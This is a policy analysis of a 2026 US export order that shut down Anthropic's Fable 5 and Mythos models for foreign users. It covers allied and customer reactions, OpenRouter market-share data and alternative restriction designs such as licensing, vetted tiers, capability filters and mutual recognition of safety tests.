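Splitting an AI service by region can hide a pattern of incidents. Suppose a model gives the same dangerous medical advice to twelve people, two in each of six regions. An authority with all twelve reports would probably investigate, while six authorities with two each might dismiss them as isolated errors. The developer would still have all the reports, unless local data storage rules stopped it from combining them. Regulators could solve much of the problem by exchanging reports. Finding the pattern would take longer if the regional versions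 differed, because each authority would first have to check whether its own version had the fault.

Customers who lose access to a service monitored for misuse may switch to an unmonitored one, such as a reseller or an open-weight model on a private computer. Most people who switch only want to do ordinary work, though, and serious criminals could have downloaded an open-weight model anyway. The concern is the people in between, such as a teenager interested in hacking who would have stayed with a filtered service but now learns to run an unfiltered model.

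Other countries may also retaliate. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning, in its share-sale filing, that China could limit access to American models, platforms and applications in return. That would change little for chatbots, which both sides already block. China has more powerful ways to respond outside AI. It has cut off rare earths to gain the upper hand in trade talks, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

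Allies could retaliate too. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, points out that the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and that Britain has much of the world's capacity for testing AI. These allies are unlikely to stop selling chips or chip-making equipment over an eighteen-day shutdown, because their own companies would lose sales. They would lose much less by refusing to share test results, and that would harm safety more directly.

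A government that can switch off a service for chosen foreigners may use that power for purposes other than safety. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it issued the June order. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The timing doesn't prove that this dispute led to the order, and the White House soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well. But the suspicion alone is harmful, because a foreign government that thinks Washington is retaliating against a company may ignore a genuine warning about a dangerous model.

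Companies can also use regional splits as leverage, as Apple reportedly did by keeping Siri AI off European iPhones. Lancieri and colleagues warn that companies may play governments off against each other, causing a race to the bottom in AI regulation. They think this has already begun with privacy protection and AI safety laws.

### What customers abroad said they would do

After the June order, many foreign companies said they wanted to depend less on American suppliers, but there is much less evidence that they acted on that wish.

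German companies were worried about depending on cloud providers before the order. In a survey of 155 managers in the winter of 2025 to 2026, 83 per cent thought it realistic that a provider could cut them off, but only 57 per cent had a plan for switching, according to Heise's *Cloud dependency*. On 17 June, Reuters reported a survey of 603 companies by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, in which 85 per cent thought Germany too dependent on American cloud companies, up from 78 per cent a year earlier. Nearly 40 per cent would accept a worse service that processed data only in Germany, up from 27 per cent. Bitkom published these results five days after the order, so most companies probably answered before it.

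The ifo Institute, a Munich economic research institute, surveyed 5,600 German companies in July, after the models had returned. Kiara (2026), a summary written with AI help, reports that 88 per cent used American cloud services, software or AI, and 31 per cent depended heavily on them. Only 32 per cent considered this very risky, and 42 per cent of those aware of the risk planned to do nothing. ayedo's *Weekly Backlog Week 35/2026* (2026), a digest from a German cloud company, says their reasons were the cost and effort of switching and a lack of alternatives. When ifo asked about possible responses, 34 per cent named European providers, nearly 30 per cent a wider mix of suppliers and 19 per cent open-source software.

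In the autumn, 59 per cent of German companies doubted the reliability of the United States, according to Bitkom's *Midterms* (2026). Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026) found that 96 per cent would prefer to use AI from Germany. Preferences are a weak guide to purchases, especially when Germany has no frontier developer. The Canadian AI company Cohere reported a "huge" amount of interest after the order, according to European Business Magazine's *‘The AI War Has Already Begun’*, but interest doesn't necessarily lead to sales.

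### What customers did

Some large European companies were already using several suppliers before June, according to Marchandon's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision said so at a Paris trade fair in the week after the order. Siemens used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as well as American and European models. Renault also worked with DeepSeek, but not yet in a meaningful way. The order and the rising cost of running AI agents both gave the companies a reason to go further.

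The best public figures on actual use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) added up OpenRouter's traffic for June.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
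| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Total traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 four days after the order, and *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that it took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The figures don't support this very well. The five Chinese developers' combined share of the traffic fell from 66.8 per cent in the first week of June to 65.8 per cent in the last, so Z.ai may have taken its new customers mainly from other Chinese developers. The article's report of a zero share for Z.ai is also doubtful, since its daily figures show developers using an older GLM model in early June.

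Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. Its share fell because the market grew faster. Part of the fall from its peak came from the loss of Fable 5, which nobody could use. The figures aren't broken down by country, so we can't tell from them whether foreigners left faster than Americans.

Chinese models were popular on OpenRouter long before June. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%*, citing CNBC, reports that their share of business use averaged 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025 and was at least 30 per cent in every week from 8 February 2026. Their prices were 60 to 90 per cent lower than American ones. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Bloomberg put the Chinese share of American companies' use at about 60 per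 cent by late July. A rule against foreigners would affect American companies only if it shut the model down for everyone, and by then they had Fable 5 back, so their move to Chinese models is much easier to explain by price. In August, Fortune (2026) put the Chinese share of all OpenRouter traffic at over 60 per cent, much the same as in early June.

OpenRouter is also an unusual market, because large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud company, and these figures leave out those purchases. Tokens measure text rather than money, so a cheap model that uses more text can gain a large share of the traffic without earning much. GLM-5.2 cost a tenth as much as Fable 5 per token, but *Quantitative Analysis* reports that it used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 needed 16,000.

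The June order probably didn't drive many customers to unmonitored models. The shutdown was short, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies had built anything on it. A longer shutdown of a model that companies had used for a year could push many more of them to switch.

New suppliers tried to benefit from the order. *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Tokyo's Sakana AI and Beijing's 360 Security had launched models as alternatives to Mythos and Fable. Sakana's was a small model that coordinates other models, so it was not really a replacement.

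A company that adds a second supplier reduces the damage if one cuts it off. But as Okhodjaev points out, a company with a downloaded Chinese model still depends on the model's developer for updates and can't check what the developer optimised it for. A bank already exposed to American sanctions would also need to consider how regulators might view its use of Chinese technology.

### Do export controls suit software?

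The R Street Institute argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can track a shipment of chips by serial number, assess the building where the buyer keeps them and visit later to check they are still there. An online service has only a user's email address, network address and registration form, which doesn't ask for nationality. VPNs hide a user's location, and Lutnick's order did nothing to stop an American from using Fable 5 and forwarding the answers to a foreigner.

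This argument is good for a model's answers and better for open-weight models. It is less convincing for hosted models, because the developer can cut off access to them. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in one evening, which no customs service could do with a chip. The government could easily stop everyone from using the model, but it had no way to stop only the people it was worried about. Identity checks could change that, although a permitted user could still forward the answers.

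R Street also argues that Commerce discredits export controls when it uses them against one company without notice or published criteria. That could weaken controls on chips, which depend on allied governments that may be less willing to help if they think Washington applies its rules arbitrarily. Export controls can also backfire. Under the old limits on encryption, companies made weak software for export that later exposed Americans to attack as well.

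### Narrower designs

Governments, companies and researchers have suggested several ways to restrict a model abroad without shutting it down for everyone. They would have had very different effects in June 2026.

| Design | Fable 5 on the night of 12 June | Mythos 5 on the night of 12 June | What Anthropic would have had to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for allied countries | Probably still off for everyone | On for American and allied partners | Nationality, or location if Commerce accepted it |
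| Vetted-customer tiers | Off for the public | On for listed organisations | The customer's organisation |
| Limits on particular abilities | On, with hacking and some coding requests blocked | Off or heavily restricted | Nothing about the user |
| Notice and appeal | On until a deadline | On until a deadline | Nothing until the deadline |
| Mutual recognition of tests | No immediate change | No immediate change | Nothing |

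#### Licences for allied countries

Britain in effect asked for this when it sought an exemption. At the G7 summit that week, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models, DW reported. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had already sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips and model weights. It upset European partners such as Portugal and Austria by putting them in the middle tier.

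Okhodjaev argues that a middle-tier country can at least object to a published list, but it can't contest or plan around a policy that Washington negotiates case by case. A published list of allies would also have helped AISI keep its access in June.

Splitting services by region would not by itself have kept Fable 5 open to the public, because Anthropic still couldn't have checked users' nationality. Regional splitting works much better if the government accepts a good-faith check of location, but then a Russian in London would have access.

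#### Vetted-customer tiers

Anthropic used this design for Project Glasswing, and Executive Order 14409 relies on a similar idea of trusted partners. If Lutnick had attached his 26 June list to the first letter, the listed organisations could have kept using Mythos 5 throughout the dispute. Anthropic already knew who they were, and their staff needed no separate checks.

The main objection is that large companies with lawyers in Washington are more likely to get onto the list than a small hospital abroad that needs the same protection. Sam Altman, whose company also had to limit a release to selected customers, said he didn't like the government "picking winners and losers for access to AI", according to *Quantitative Analysis*. Published criteria and a right to apply would help small organisations, but vetting thousands of them takes staff and time.

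#### Limits on particular abilities

Commerce could have asked on 12 June for a temporary block on all security work, with those requests going to the older Opus 4.8. A lawyer in Lyon could then have kept using Fable 5 to check contracts. Mayer Brown reads the June order narrowly, as a control on offensive output, which points to this design. Anthropic later did something similar when it brought back Fable 5 with a stricter classifier for everyone.

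Filtering is the best fit for a hosted public model because it doesn't require the company to identify anyone. But officials doubted that Anthropic's filters would hold, and a broader filter from the same company might not have reassured them. A crude filter also blocks a lot of ordinary programming, because finding a bug in one's own code looks much like finding one in someone else's. When Fable 5 returned with some coding and debugging tasks rerouted to Opus 4.8, some developers called it a "bait and switch".

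#### Notice periods and appeal

Anthropic wants a statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, and R Street criticised the lack of notice in June. Three weeks' notice might have let Anthropic finish its new classifier before any shutdown, but the company might also have worked more slowly while the model was still earning money.

Customers can't stockpile access to a hosted model as they can chips, so governments have less reason to restrict it without notice. Given notice, a rival laboratory could still rush to copy the model's answers, and a hostile hacker would know how long the model would remain available. In an emergency, a government could issue an immediate order that expires after ten days unless officials give reasons to an independent reviewer. That would have cut the June shutdown almost in half if the reviewer had sided with Anthropic. Otherwise, Anthropic would at least have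 been told what it was supposed to fix.

#### Mutual recognition of tests

If six authorities each require their own 2,000-hour test of every update to a single worldwide model, three updates a year take 36,000 hours of testing, the same as testing six separate versions. If the authorities accept one another's results, testing takes 6,000 hours.

Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, proposes that European countries and other middle powers, such as Britain, India, South Korea, Japan and Canada, align how they evaluate models and monitor incidents, and that governments hold regular talks with developers before release. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), Faveri, Shank and colleagues suggest that certification and assurance could connect different countries' rules. Countries could keep their own laws as long as they agreed on what a test measures and trusted whoever carried it out. Lancieri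 and colleagues expect such cooperation mostly among like-minded countries, because governments see AI leadership as too important for a worldwide agreement.

Mutual recognition would not have prevented the June order. If Washington had given formal weight to AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, it would have had a better technical case for the order, and Anthropic would have known more clearly what to fix. AISI might also have kept its access and tested the new classifier before Fable 5 went back on sale.

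Recognition also carries a risk, because if five authorities rely on a sixth and it misses a flaw, all six miss it. They could share routine measurements, such as how well a model writes malware with its safeguards removed, while several teams independently try to break each new set of safeguards.
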